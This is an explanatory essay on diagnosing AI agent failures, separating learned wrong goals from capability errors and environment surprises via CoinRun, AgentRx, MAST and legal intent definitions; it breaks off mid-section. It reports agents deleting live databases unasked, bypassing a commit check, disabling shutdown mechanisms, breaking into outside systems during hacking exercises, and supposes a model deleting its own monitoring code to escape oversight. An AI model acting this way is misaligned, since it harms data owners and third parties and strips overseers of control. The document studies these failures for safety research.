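# Classifying AI agent failures by the gap between intended and actual outcome

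## Three kinds of failure and three outcomes to compare

An AI agent is a computer system, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages and reading what comes back. Sometimes the result is not what anyone asked for. Researchers in a young field study why, under names such as root-cause attribution, failure diagnosis and model forensics. Much of their work is classification, since the same bad result can have very different causes. Courts have long faced a similar problem when a gunman shoots the wrong man, or when his victim dies in a way he never planned, and lawyers have developed categories for such gaps between intention and outcome. It is far from obvious whether those categories also work for AI agent failures.

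A developer tells an agent to delete a test database, a disposable copy that programmers use to try things out, but the agent deletes the live database containing the customers' records. The agent may have been trained in environments where every database was disposable and deleting all of them earned the same reward as deleting the right one, so it learned to delete databases indiscriminately. It may instead have been trying to delete the test database and confused two similar names. Or a colleague may have pointed the address labelled "test" at the live server an hour earlier, and the agent had no way to detect the change. In all three cases the customers' records are gone, and the last command in the log may well be the same.

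Real incidents come close to this. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, announced that a coding agent had wiped the company's live database in nine seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the real system, when it hit an obstacle and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume. When the founder asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. That sounds like a lapse of competence. But the founder put more of the blame on the cloud provider, whose interface carried out destructive commands without confirmation and whose access tokens worked across all environments. And nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so its goals come under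 suspicion as well. (The provider's help eventually brought the story to a happy end, as PC Gamer reported.)

Three months later, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relayed a developer's account of a simpler mix-up. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, had given a tool the address of a live database instead of the address of a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool wipes and rebuilds. The tool worked as designed and reset all 22 tables.

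The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the developer. The *trace* is the record of the run, including the instructions, any reasoning the model wrote down, its tool calls and their results, and the changes to the environment. Each of the three versions of the database story illustrates a different class of failure.

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but is not the intended one, like the agent with the habit of deleting every database it can reach. A *capability error* is a failure to reach the right goal because of a fault in perception, knowledge, reasoning or execution, such as confusing two names. An *environment surprise* is a failure caused by a fact about the world that a competent agent with the same information could not be expected to allow for, such as the silently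 redirected address. To apply this last definition, somebody has to decide what to expect of a competent agent, and people will disagree, for example, about whether it should have counted the customer records before deleting anything.

### The coin at the end of the level

The distinction between wrong goals and missing abilities comes from experiments on small game-playing agents, which are still its clearest illustration. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

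Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging the hazards as skilfully as before. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour the goal the researchers intended, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

In their slides on the work, Langosco and colleagues compare this failure with one in which the agent no longer played capably after they changed the contrast of the images it receives. In the paper's measurements, a capability failure means that the agent dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level.

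The formal definition uses the same comparison. For a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions in a run, let $p_{agt}(\tau)$ be its probability if it came from something pursuing a reward, averaged over the rewards it might be pursuing. Let $p_{dev}(\tau)$ be its probability if it came from a device, meaning a policy optimised for nothing in particular. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs there, $p_{agt}(\tau) > p_{dev}(\tau)$. Roughly, the agent does badly in a way that looks more like pursuing a goal than like breaking down.

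Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the agent must also be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise they would call the result a failure of capability. In their leading example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. Paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and kept losing points, even though it could observe its score falling. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The stuck agent did less harm, because doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas competently following the wrong partner led to a heavily negative score.

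Neither definition requires a goal to be written down inside the system. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly, and count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. The "agent's aim" therefore means the result its behaviour was in fact directed at, and using the term does not imply that machines have desires.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization more generally. If an agent's training environment doesn't distinguish between two substantially different goals, the agent may pursue the unintended one elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain the concept, and distinguishes it from *goal misspecification*, where the developer or user gives the system a goal that poorly represents what they want. In one experiment the report cites, feedback on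 answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A developer who types the wrong database name has also misspecified the goal. An investigator therefore needs to know both what the principal wanted and what the principal typed before blaming the agent.

Good results can mislead as much as bad ones. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a conventionally trained agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. The difference could come entirely from better avoidance of lava and monsters, so the result may not be even a partial success. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

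### Two gaps

An investigator has three things to compare: what the principal intended, what the agent aimed at, and what happened.

| Case | Principal intended | Agent aimed at | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin moved | Collecting the coin | Reaching the right-hand end | Agent reached the end, often without the coin |
| Spheres, view upside down | Visiting the spheres in order | Nothing that its behaviour reveals | Agent got stuck |
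| Database, habit from training | Test database gone | Every reachable database gone | Both databases gone |
| Database, names confused | Test database gone | Test database gone | Live database gone |
| Database, address redirected | Test database gone | Test database gone | Live database gone |

The gap between the principal's intention and the agent's aim is a difference in goals. It is the only gap in the CoinRun case and in the database story with the trained habit, since the agent got what it was aiming for. The gap between the agent's aim and the actual result can come from a false belief, clumsy execution, or the environment. The last two rows of the table are word for word the same, although one describes a capability error and the other an environment surprise. To tell them apart, one has to ask what the agent could have known, because comparing outcomes is not enough.

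A gap about goals need not come from training, either. An agent may misread its instructions and then competently do the wrong thing. Under the definitions above, this is a capability error because the fault lies in the reading, but the agent still has the wrong goal for that run. Current diagnostic schemes tend to come no closer than this to the idea of a wrong goal. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collected 170 failed runs and sorted the decisive failure in each into one of nine categories, including invented information, misread tool output and system failure. No category covers a wrong goal learned in training. The closest is for agents that misinterpret the user's goal or constraints and so form the wrong plan, which accounted for 15% of failures on simulated retail tasks and none in a system for diagnosing cloud outages. Those runs may have contained no learned wrong goals,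 but annotators who derive their categories from traces would be unlikely to create one for a cause in training, which traces don't record.

### Where criminal law fits

In ordinary criminal cases, courts consider only the second gap, between what the defendant intended and what happened, because a defendant has no principal whose wishes set the standard. Four categories cover most of the ways intention and outcome can differ.

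- **Wrong target.** A gunman shoots the man he is aiming at, having taken him for somebody else.
- **Missed target.** A gunman aims at the right man, and the bullet hits a bystander.
- **Unplanned route.** The result comes about by a path that the defendant did not plan, as when a man poisons his enemy, who dies in a crash on the way to hospital.
- **Mistaken belief.** A hunter fires at what he takes for a deer, and it is a walker.

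All of these have recognisable counterparts among agents. An agent that confuses two database names looks much like the gunman who mistakes one person for another. The main difficulty for the comparison with law is the agent that succeeds at the wrong thing. An assassin who kills his intended victim exactly as planned raises no question of mistake, and the CoinRun agent that reaches the end of its level likewise makes no error that any of the four categories would cover. So the legal scheme could sort capability errors and environment surprises rather well but have no place for goal misgeneralization, which is arguably the class that matters most. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence only leads to accidents.

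If the outcome matches the agent's goal and the principal is still unhappy, an investigator can conclude that the goal was wrong, but only with evidence of the goal that is independent of the outcome. An investigator who infers the goal from the outcome ("it deleted the live database, so that must be what it was after") will always find that the two match, and will diagnose a wrong goal every time.

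### Did the agent know?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, divides the cases differently. It distinguishes *misalignment*, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from *mistakes*, where the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. In its example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

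Misalignment and mistakes do not map directly onto wrong goals and the other two classes of failure. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind trace mistakes to "a lack of capabilities or information", which puts the confused names and the redirected address in one category although they belong to different classes. A bigger problem is the meaning of "know". In the everyday sense, the CoinRun agent knows nothing about its designers' wishes, so its failure would be a mistake. Shah and colleagues, however, list goal misgeneralization as a source of misalignment, which they can do because they use "know" very broadly. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. These are factors present in the system or its training, even ones the system could not put into words. *Extrinsic reasons* lie in surroundings that nobody told the system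 about, as when it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral.

This broad sense covers much besides wrong goals, including biased loan decisions and rewards that the designers got wrong. It is also hard to separate from capability errors. The same authors classify an AI system's failure to notice sarcasm in a text, which leads it to recommend glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, as a mistake. Yet a tendency to miss sarcasm is surely something in the model. A later essay, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, uses a simpler test, under which an action is misaligned if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and took it anyway. This test is easier to apply, and it would not classify the CoinRun agent's behavior as misaligned.

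An agent can also knowingly misbehave while pursuing only the goal it was assigned. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real third parties' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The company first judged the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic (2026) changed the verdict to misalignment, although the outcomes were the same. It cited reasoning biased towards carrying on and a reckless willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task, but found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. One can make this case fit the first gap by saying that the principal wanted the exercise solved without harm to outsiders and the agent wanted it solved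 regardless, but it is quite different from the case of an agent that runs past the coin.

The two schemes can be used together, since whether an agent knew and what it aimed at are separate questions. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of countermeasure each requires, and did not design their scheme as a strict classification.

### What the verdict decides

Classifying failures is useful because different kinds need different repairs. If the agent learned the wrong goal, the training has to change. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. If the agent lacked ability, the remedy may be a better model, clearer instructions or better tools. If the environment was at fault, the environment needs repair. After the July database loss, Antipov relayed the usual advice for such repairs, including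 separate test databases, read-only access by default, and human confirmation before any command that deletes data.

If a team mistakes a wrong goal for a lack of skill and trains the agent to be more skilled, the agent may become more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that judges how good those results are. Better predictions would probably fix many of the agent's capability failures. But if its judgement is skewed, better predictions make it more effective at reaching the wrong results.

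Engineers who diagnose agents at scale classify faults somewhat differently. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, assign a fault to the model, to the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), to the environment, or to the grader that scores the run. Model faults lead to further training, harness faults to redesign, and environment or grader faults to repairs of the test. They warn that misattribution is wasteful and can lead to unnecessary interventions. Their model category, though, includes both wrong goals and missing abilities, and the right choice of training depends on which of the two caused the failure.

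The stakes are higher if the agent may be working against its overseers. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring its own actions. If the model was confused, for example while trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for user approval should be enough, but if it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices it and proceeds.

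A fair objection to classifying failures this way is that some safeguards work whatever the cause, so a company dealing with an outage may prefer to install them without investigating why the agent failed. Anthropic believes that its hacking incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned, whatever the models' reasoning. A confirmation step before every deletion might likewise have saved the developer's live database in the first two versions of the story, and perhaps in the third, if the prompt had shown which server the agent was really connected to. But it would not have changed the first agent's habit. If that agent were then told to clear out test accounts without a confirmation step, it might delete customers' accounts too.

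## Establishing what was intended and where the run departed from it

An investigator can start explaining a failed run by writing down what the principal wanted and finding the point in the trace where the run went wrong and stayed wrong. Neither step by itself shows whether the cause was a wrong goal, a capability error or an environment surprise, but a mistake in either tends to make the final classification wrong.

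### Recording the intended outcome

The evidence for the intended outcome is the instructions, any policy the agent had to follow, and the context, such as what the system was for and what the principal had asked for before. It is best to write the outcome down before reading the agent's explanation. An agent that has wiped a live database may explain that it took "clean up the databases" to cover all of them, and anyone who has just read this will find the instruction more ambiguous than it looked beforehand. (The explanation may also be untrue.)

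The record should name the principal, because several agents may be working for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents that hold private information, allows that an act can be faithful to one principal and a failure for another. For example, if a buyer's agent refuses to reveal the buyer's top price, the buyer will be pleased, but the seller may complain of poor communication.

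The record should also list what the principal left out. In the τ-bench test, an agent serves customers of an online shop, who are played by a language model. One task involved a black lamp but didn't specify which of the several in stock, so the agent's actions had little chance of matching the answer key. Barke and colleagues attributed that failure to the user. In another run, the customer's script included a change of address that the simulated customer never mentioned. The agent failed to make the change the script called for, but nobody had asked it to. An investigator needs to know both what the principal wanted and what the agent was told, because any difference between them arose before the agent did anything.

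Gaps in instructions are often hard to see until two demands conflict. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, although they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The models were confused about whether to finish the problems or obey the shutdown instruction, though their behaviour looked like self-preservation. They stopped disabling the mechanism when researchers told them which had priority. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one particular tool, but disobeyed when the tool was corrupted. It stopped disobeying once the instructions covered what to do if the tool didn't work. So the list of omissions should include missing priorities and fallbacks as well as missing names and dates. These experiments are only suggestive, since a clearer instruction may also be more forceful, and a model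 might obey it for that reason.

### "Delete this file" or "free up disk space"

Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete a large file because the disk is full. The agent deletes it, but the disk stays full because a backup program has kept a copy. If the intended outcome was to remove the file, the run succeeded and the developer's plan was at fault. If it was to free up disk space, the run failed, and the investigator has to ask whether the agent could have known about the copy.

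Suppose the agent keeps the file and deletes a folder of old logs instead. It has disobeyed or hit the wrong target under the narrow description, but under the broad one it has succeeded by other means, provided nobody needs the logs. The investigator should record the request at both levels, along with whatever the principal would have taken for granted, such as the survival of files that people still use. If the verdict changes with the level of description, the investigator should report that rather than choose the level that gives the neater answer.

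What the agent is judged to have aimed at depends just as much on how the situation is described. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows this with a version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a loop of side track, where it hits a man and stops before it can rejoin the main line. If a model of the situation has separate variables for the collision and the death, the paper's definition implies that the person intended only the collision. If one variable stands for both, it implies that the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and suggest that the coarser model suits somebody who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. For AI agents, this suggests that the description should follow the distinctions the agent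 itself appears to have drawn. For example, it should separate "remove the volume" from "remove the customers' records" only if the agent appears to have done so.

### What it means for an agent to intend something

Several researchers have tried to define intention so that it applies to machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea is roughly that someone who performs an action intends an outcome if they would not have performed it had it made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the value of the possible results weighted by their probability. Let $\mathbb{E}[u(a)]$ be the expected utility of the action $a$ that the agent took. Let $\mathbb{E}[u(a', O \leftarrow o_a)]$ be the expected utility of some other action $a'$ if the variables $O$ nevertheless took the values that $a$ would have given them. The agent intends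 to affect the variables in $O$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}[u(a', O \leftarrow o_a)]$$

and no smaller set of variables satisfies the condition. In other words, once these results are guaranteed, the agent has no further reason to prefer $a$. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps out side effects. To intend a particular result, the agent must also consider it possible and like it at least as much as any other value those variables might take.

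$REF(a)$ is the set of alternatives to compare with $a$. Whoever applies the definition has to choose this set, and the choice can change which outcomes count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man picks a job that will impress his girlfriend over an equally paid one that would please his parents. He intended both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is taking no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

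*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition and corrects what they see as a serious fault in it. Their example is a video recommendation algorithm whose goal is to keep people watching. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. The older definition selects the best possible result, so it implies that the algorithm intends "watching" only when the user is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. This restricts intention to outcomes that the agent believes it can influence, which seems clearly right for diagnosing failures.

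*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from legal sources. An agent *directly* intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely. For example, an assassin who attempts a near-impossible shot and hits still intended to hit. The agent also intends any steps necessary to an intended result. Ashton also defines *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain if it achieves its aim. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance money. He does not want to kill the passengers, but that does not excuse him in law.

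One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent seems too broad. It counts a result as the agent's aim if the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. Taken literally, this makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, since the bomber could have stayed at home, and leaves little for oblique intent to cover.

A delivery drone example in Ashton's (2020) *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* shows where the definitions differ. The drone crosses a city of nine squares, from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The central square is a no-fly zone. The route straight through it is 2.8 units long, and the route around it is 3.4.

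If the drone flies straight through, Ashton concludes that it directly intended to enter the zone, because it chose the move and rated the central square above the neighbouring ones. Under the other two definitions, the answer depends on how the outcome is described, as it did for the person at the trolley lever. If the outcome is the drone's position, they also find intent, since a drone that was going to end up in the centre anyway would have no reason to steer there. They find no intent if the outcome is the disturbance to a hospital below, because the drone would take the short cut even if the patients were going to be disturbed regardless.

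Next, suppose the drone steers north to go around the zone, but a gust blows it in. Under all three definitions, it did not intend to enter. Someone with only a map of the flight path could not tell this flight from the first, but the drone's planned route and its expected cost of 3.4 would distinguish them.

In the last variation, the city has lifted the no-fly zone, but a skyscraper now stands beside the final diagonal, and flying close to it is an offence. The drone assigns no value to the skyscraper. Under the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues, the close pass is an unintended side effect, because the drone would choose the same route even if every route went past the building. Ashton calls the pass obliquely intended if the drone knew it was almost certain to happen. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique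 intent* (2021), Ashton adds this category to the older definitions because a narrow notion of intent can label unacceptable results as mere side effects.

For sorting agent failures, the narrower notion is the better guide to the agent's aim, and the record should list foreseen side effects separately. An agent that clears shared logs, knowing they include a colleague's only records, may be trying only to free disk space. Listing the loss of the records as its aim would suggest that the agent wants to destroy data, which calls for a different repair, but leaving the loss out would hide that the agent knew about it.

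### Testing for an aim

Ward and colleagues also turn their definition into an experiment. It compares the agent's behaviour in an environment $M$, written $\Gamma(M)$, with its behaviour in $M_o$, the same environment with the outcome $o$ already guaranteed. If the behaviour changes, so that $\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_o)$, that is evidence that the agent was trying to bring about $o$. The full version also handles outcomes that the agent wants only in combination. The investigator doesn't need to know the agent's utilities or inspect its internals.

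CoinRun fits the test well. The agent that ran past the coin kept to its course even with the coin directly in front of it, so it was not going right only to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course. The same test could also apply to the database story. If the test database is already gone, an agent that had confused two names should have nothing left to do, while one with a habit of deleting every database should keep deleting.

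With language models, the intervention is an edit to the prompt. In one example, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves, but it recommended the aspirin when the message added that an ambulance was on its way. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help.

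Ward and colleagues also report a case where the test goes wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the edit named C-4, or that the name led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. Either way, the edit changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. This is a serious practical problem, because almost any sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives a language model new information. The test has also been demonstrated only a few times, on a model that is now old, and the theory behind it assumes an agent that adapts almost optimally to every change.

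Courts also infer intention from outward evidence. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and look. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent was never a simple report on inner states, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would let courts use an AI system's observable goal-directedness as a proxy for intent. But they aim to decide which humans should answer for the harm, and a proxy good enough for that may still not be enough for an engineer to work out what to retrain.

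### Whether models have motives at all

All of this assumes that the model had an aim. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the objection that models may have no coherent, human-like motives, and credits it largely to the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey. A model could be "split-brained", holding a belief at one point in a text and not at another. One internal circuit could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. If so, the question of what the model was trying to do may have no answer, or several.

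The essay responds with a less demanding definition, in which a motivation is a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. This is close to what the definitions of goal misgeneralization require, and it leads to predictions. In one case study, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a software library, but a check blocked the commit because of errors already in the code. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers suspected something like laziness, which would predict steadily fewer workarounds as the number of errors to fix fell. They found this pattern when they reduced the number of errors.

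"Laziness" here is a convenient name for a pattern and need not describe anything the model feels. I think the reply succeeds, but it limits what a single failed run can show. A factor that explains behaviour across contexts cannot be established from one context, so one run can suggest a motive but rarely prove it. According to the same essay, for some tendencies, such as trying only to appear successful, it may be undefined whether one run shows misalignment or a lack of capability.

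### Finding the critical step

Once the intended outcome is recorded, the investigator can look for where the run departed from it. Long runs contain many errors, and most may not matter. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and run code. They define the *critical step* as the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover.

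The definition excludes early errors that the agent recovers from. In one run, a web-browsing agent could not open some documents at step 3, and an earlier dataset lists this as the cause of failure. But the orchestrator detected the problem and switched to an agent that handles files. That agent downloaded a paper and then, at step 33, tried to read it from a location that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues mark step 33 because the run never recovered from that error.

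"Does not recover" is a weaker claim than "could not have recovered", although the paper uses the two almost interchangeably. In another run, it traces 22 failures back to step 5, where the browsing agent failed to find some arrival times. The run continued for over a hundred more steps, in which the agent might still have found them. An investigator should note whether the critical step made the intended outcome impossible, as deleting the only copy of a file does, or only began a period in which the agent failed to correct its mistake. In the second case, the failure to notice the mistake deserves as much attention as the mistake itself.

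Some failures may have no critical step. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, points out that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that each work as designed.

### How AgentRx does it

AgentRx includes 170 failed runs and an automatic system for diagnosing them. Of these runs, 39 come from τ-bench, 42 from Flash (Microsoft's system for diagnosing cloud incidents), 44 from Magentic-One, and 45 from a mixed sample of two earlier datasets. Three annotators read runs from the first three sources step by step, marked every failure, and then identified the critical one in each run. They derived categories from the traces, merged similar ones, and stopped when new runs produced no new categories. They then applied the resulting nine categories, unchanged, to the mixed sample. The work took 62.5 hours in total.

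To check consistency, three annotators independently labelled 30 runs. Barke and colleagues report a mean pairwise kappa of 0.89, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. (The three scores they list, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, average 0.90.) This is very high, but all 30 runs came from the three sources that had shaped the categories. Annotators could also apply the labels consistently even if the labels missed the real cause.

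The automatic system first converts each log into a common format. It then generates constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and the shop's or company's policy, and others from the instruction and the events so far. Each constraint has a guard that determines when it applies. For example, whenever the agent is about to cancel or change an order, one constraint requires that the customer has explicitly confirmed. Another checks the number of T-shirts the agent reported to the customer against a recount of the tool's output. Ordinary code checks some constraints and a language model checks the rest. The system records each violation with its evidence. A judge, also a language model, uses this record and a checklist of yes/no questions to choose the critical step and its category. It can disregard violations that it classifies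 as irrelevant.

The table compares GPT-5 judging alone with the best AgentRx result for each measure in the main trials. The figures are percentages of runs, averaged over three attempts.

| Source | Median steps in a run | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, AgentRx | Category, judge alone | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 47.0 |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
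| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Mixed sample | 10 | 51.9 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 59.3 |

The constraints help, but on long runs the system still misses the exact step more often than it finds it. Results on Flash look much better largely because there are so few steps to choose from, and the 82.5% there came from using the checklist without the violation log. In a separate trial, the judge chose the category before looking for the step, and its accuracy in locating the step on Flash rose to 88.3%. Violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator proceeded as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, and everything it did afterwards depended on that mistake. The log drew attention to a safety block at step 51, and the judge identified the block as the cause of the failure. An investigator can use such a system to find candidate steps, but should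 read backwards from each one before accepting it.

### MAST and Who&When

Who&When, an earlier dataset by Zhang and colleagues, records which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step, but does not include a set of causes. Its failure at step 3 of the document search shows how far the step where something went wrong can be from the critical step. Barke and colleagues adapted the Who&When method to look for critical steps. On τ-bench, the adapted method found 18.8% of them, compared with 42.7% for AgentRx.

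Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and has 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises its three groups as system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. "Misalignment" here means poor coordination, such as ignoring another agent's message, not learned wrong goals. MAST is better suited to showing what tends to go wrong in a system than to explaining one run. It also has no labels for system failures, blocked access, malformed tool calls or missing tools, so an investigator who relied on it might miss an environment surprise. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart.

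MAST has a useful category for failing to ask for clarification, since a vague request does not automatically excuse the agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to its own agents' runs, reports a figure of 6.8% for this category.

### The garden hose

In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger pending order. The agent cancelled the entire order.

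The customer wanted to cancel the hose and still receive the rest of the order. The shop's policy did not allow customers to cancel part of a pending order, so the agent could not do this. The main omission to look for is therefore what the customer would have preferred on learning of the policy. They might have kept the hose or cancelled the whole order, and a competent agent would have asked which they wanted.

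According to the annotators, the agent mistakenly believed that it could cancel a single item. If so, it had the same aim as the customer. It did not aim at the loss of the other goods and, since it didn't expect that loss, did not obliquely intend it either. A good check would be to rerun the task with the hose already removed. If the agent still cancelled the order, that would cast serious doubt on the annotators' account.

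The critical step is step 33, where the agent cancelled the order. The agent's mistaken belief may well have formed earlier, but until it cancelled the order, it could still have checked the policy and told the customer. The rule was in the policy the agent was supposed to follow, so this is a capability error, not an environment surprise.

Barke and colleagues label the failure "intent–plan misalignment", their category for misunderstanding the user's goal or constraints. The agent understood what the customer wanted but misunderstood what the shop's system allowed, though the label suggests it had the wrong goal. In another run, an agent also tried to remove part of an order, using a tool for swapping items. The tool rejected the request because it included no replacement item, and the annotators called this an "invalid invocation". The two agents made much the same mistake but received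 different labels because the first tool carried out a damaging command and the second rejected a malformed one.

### Could any category register a wrong goal?

The next table gives the percentage of critical failures in each category and the category's usual class. Category names are paraphrased.

| Critical failure | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Mixed sample | Usual class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
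| Departing from instructions or plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 | Capability error |
| Inventing or omitting information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 | Capability error |
| Malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | Capability error |
| Misreading tool output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 | Capability error |
| Misunderstanding goal or constraints | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 | Capability error |
| Information missing from the request | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | Depends on whether the agent should have asked |
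| No tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 | Depends on whether the agent could tell |
| Blocked by a safety policy or website | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 | Environment surprise, if unforeseeable |
| Connection failure | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 | Environment surprise |

On this mapping, capability errors account for 59% to 93% of the critical failures, depending on the source. These figures are approximate for several reasons. For instance, the table records no malformed tool calls as critical on τ-bench, although the annotators traced the rejected swap, which is a τ-bench run, to a malformed call. It can also be hard for an automatic judge to distinguish the agent's errors from faults in its environment. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the server was unreachable, but the violation log consisted mostly of checks on how the agent had written the query.

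Requests with missing information fit the three classes worst, because the principal may be at fault. They are also the largest category on τ-bench, and the judge identified none of them correctly in the two configurations for which Barke and colleagues give a breakdown. This may be because missing information, unlike a broken rule, leaves no evidence in a trace. The judge's failure is a good reason for a person to list what a request omits before any automatic diagnosis begins.

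Under the checklist, a learned wrong goal is difficult to fit into any of these rows. An agent counts as departing from instructions only if it has the same goal as the user, and as misunderstanding the goal only if it pursues the wrong objective because it misunderstood. An agent that understood the request and competently pursued something else meets neither condition. MAST's "task derailment" category would include such an agent, but would group it with agents that had lost track of the task.

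The AgentRx checklist has a tenth option, "inconclusive", which the judge should use sparingly and only if it writes its own label for the failure. The judge could use this option to label a learned wrong goal. But a judge that sees only one failed trace would need evidence for that label, and the best evidence comes from other runs in which the investigator changes the situation and the agent still pursues the same unwanted result.

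## What a trace can and cannot show

If the model is still available, an investigator can do more than read the trace. They can stop the run at any point and ask the model a question, show it one piece of evidence on its own, or change a line and let the run continue. These methods help explain why an agent acted as it did, which is seldom clear from its actions alone. But all of them can mislead, and an investigator who relies on only one may well misclassify the failure.

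### Two verdicts on the same runs

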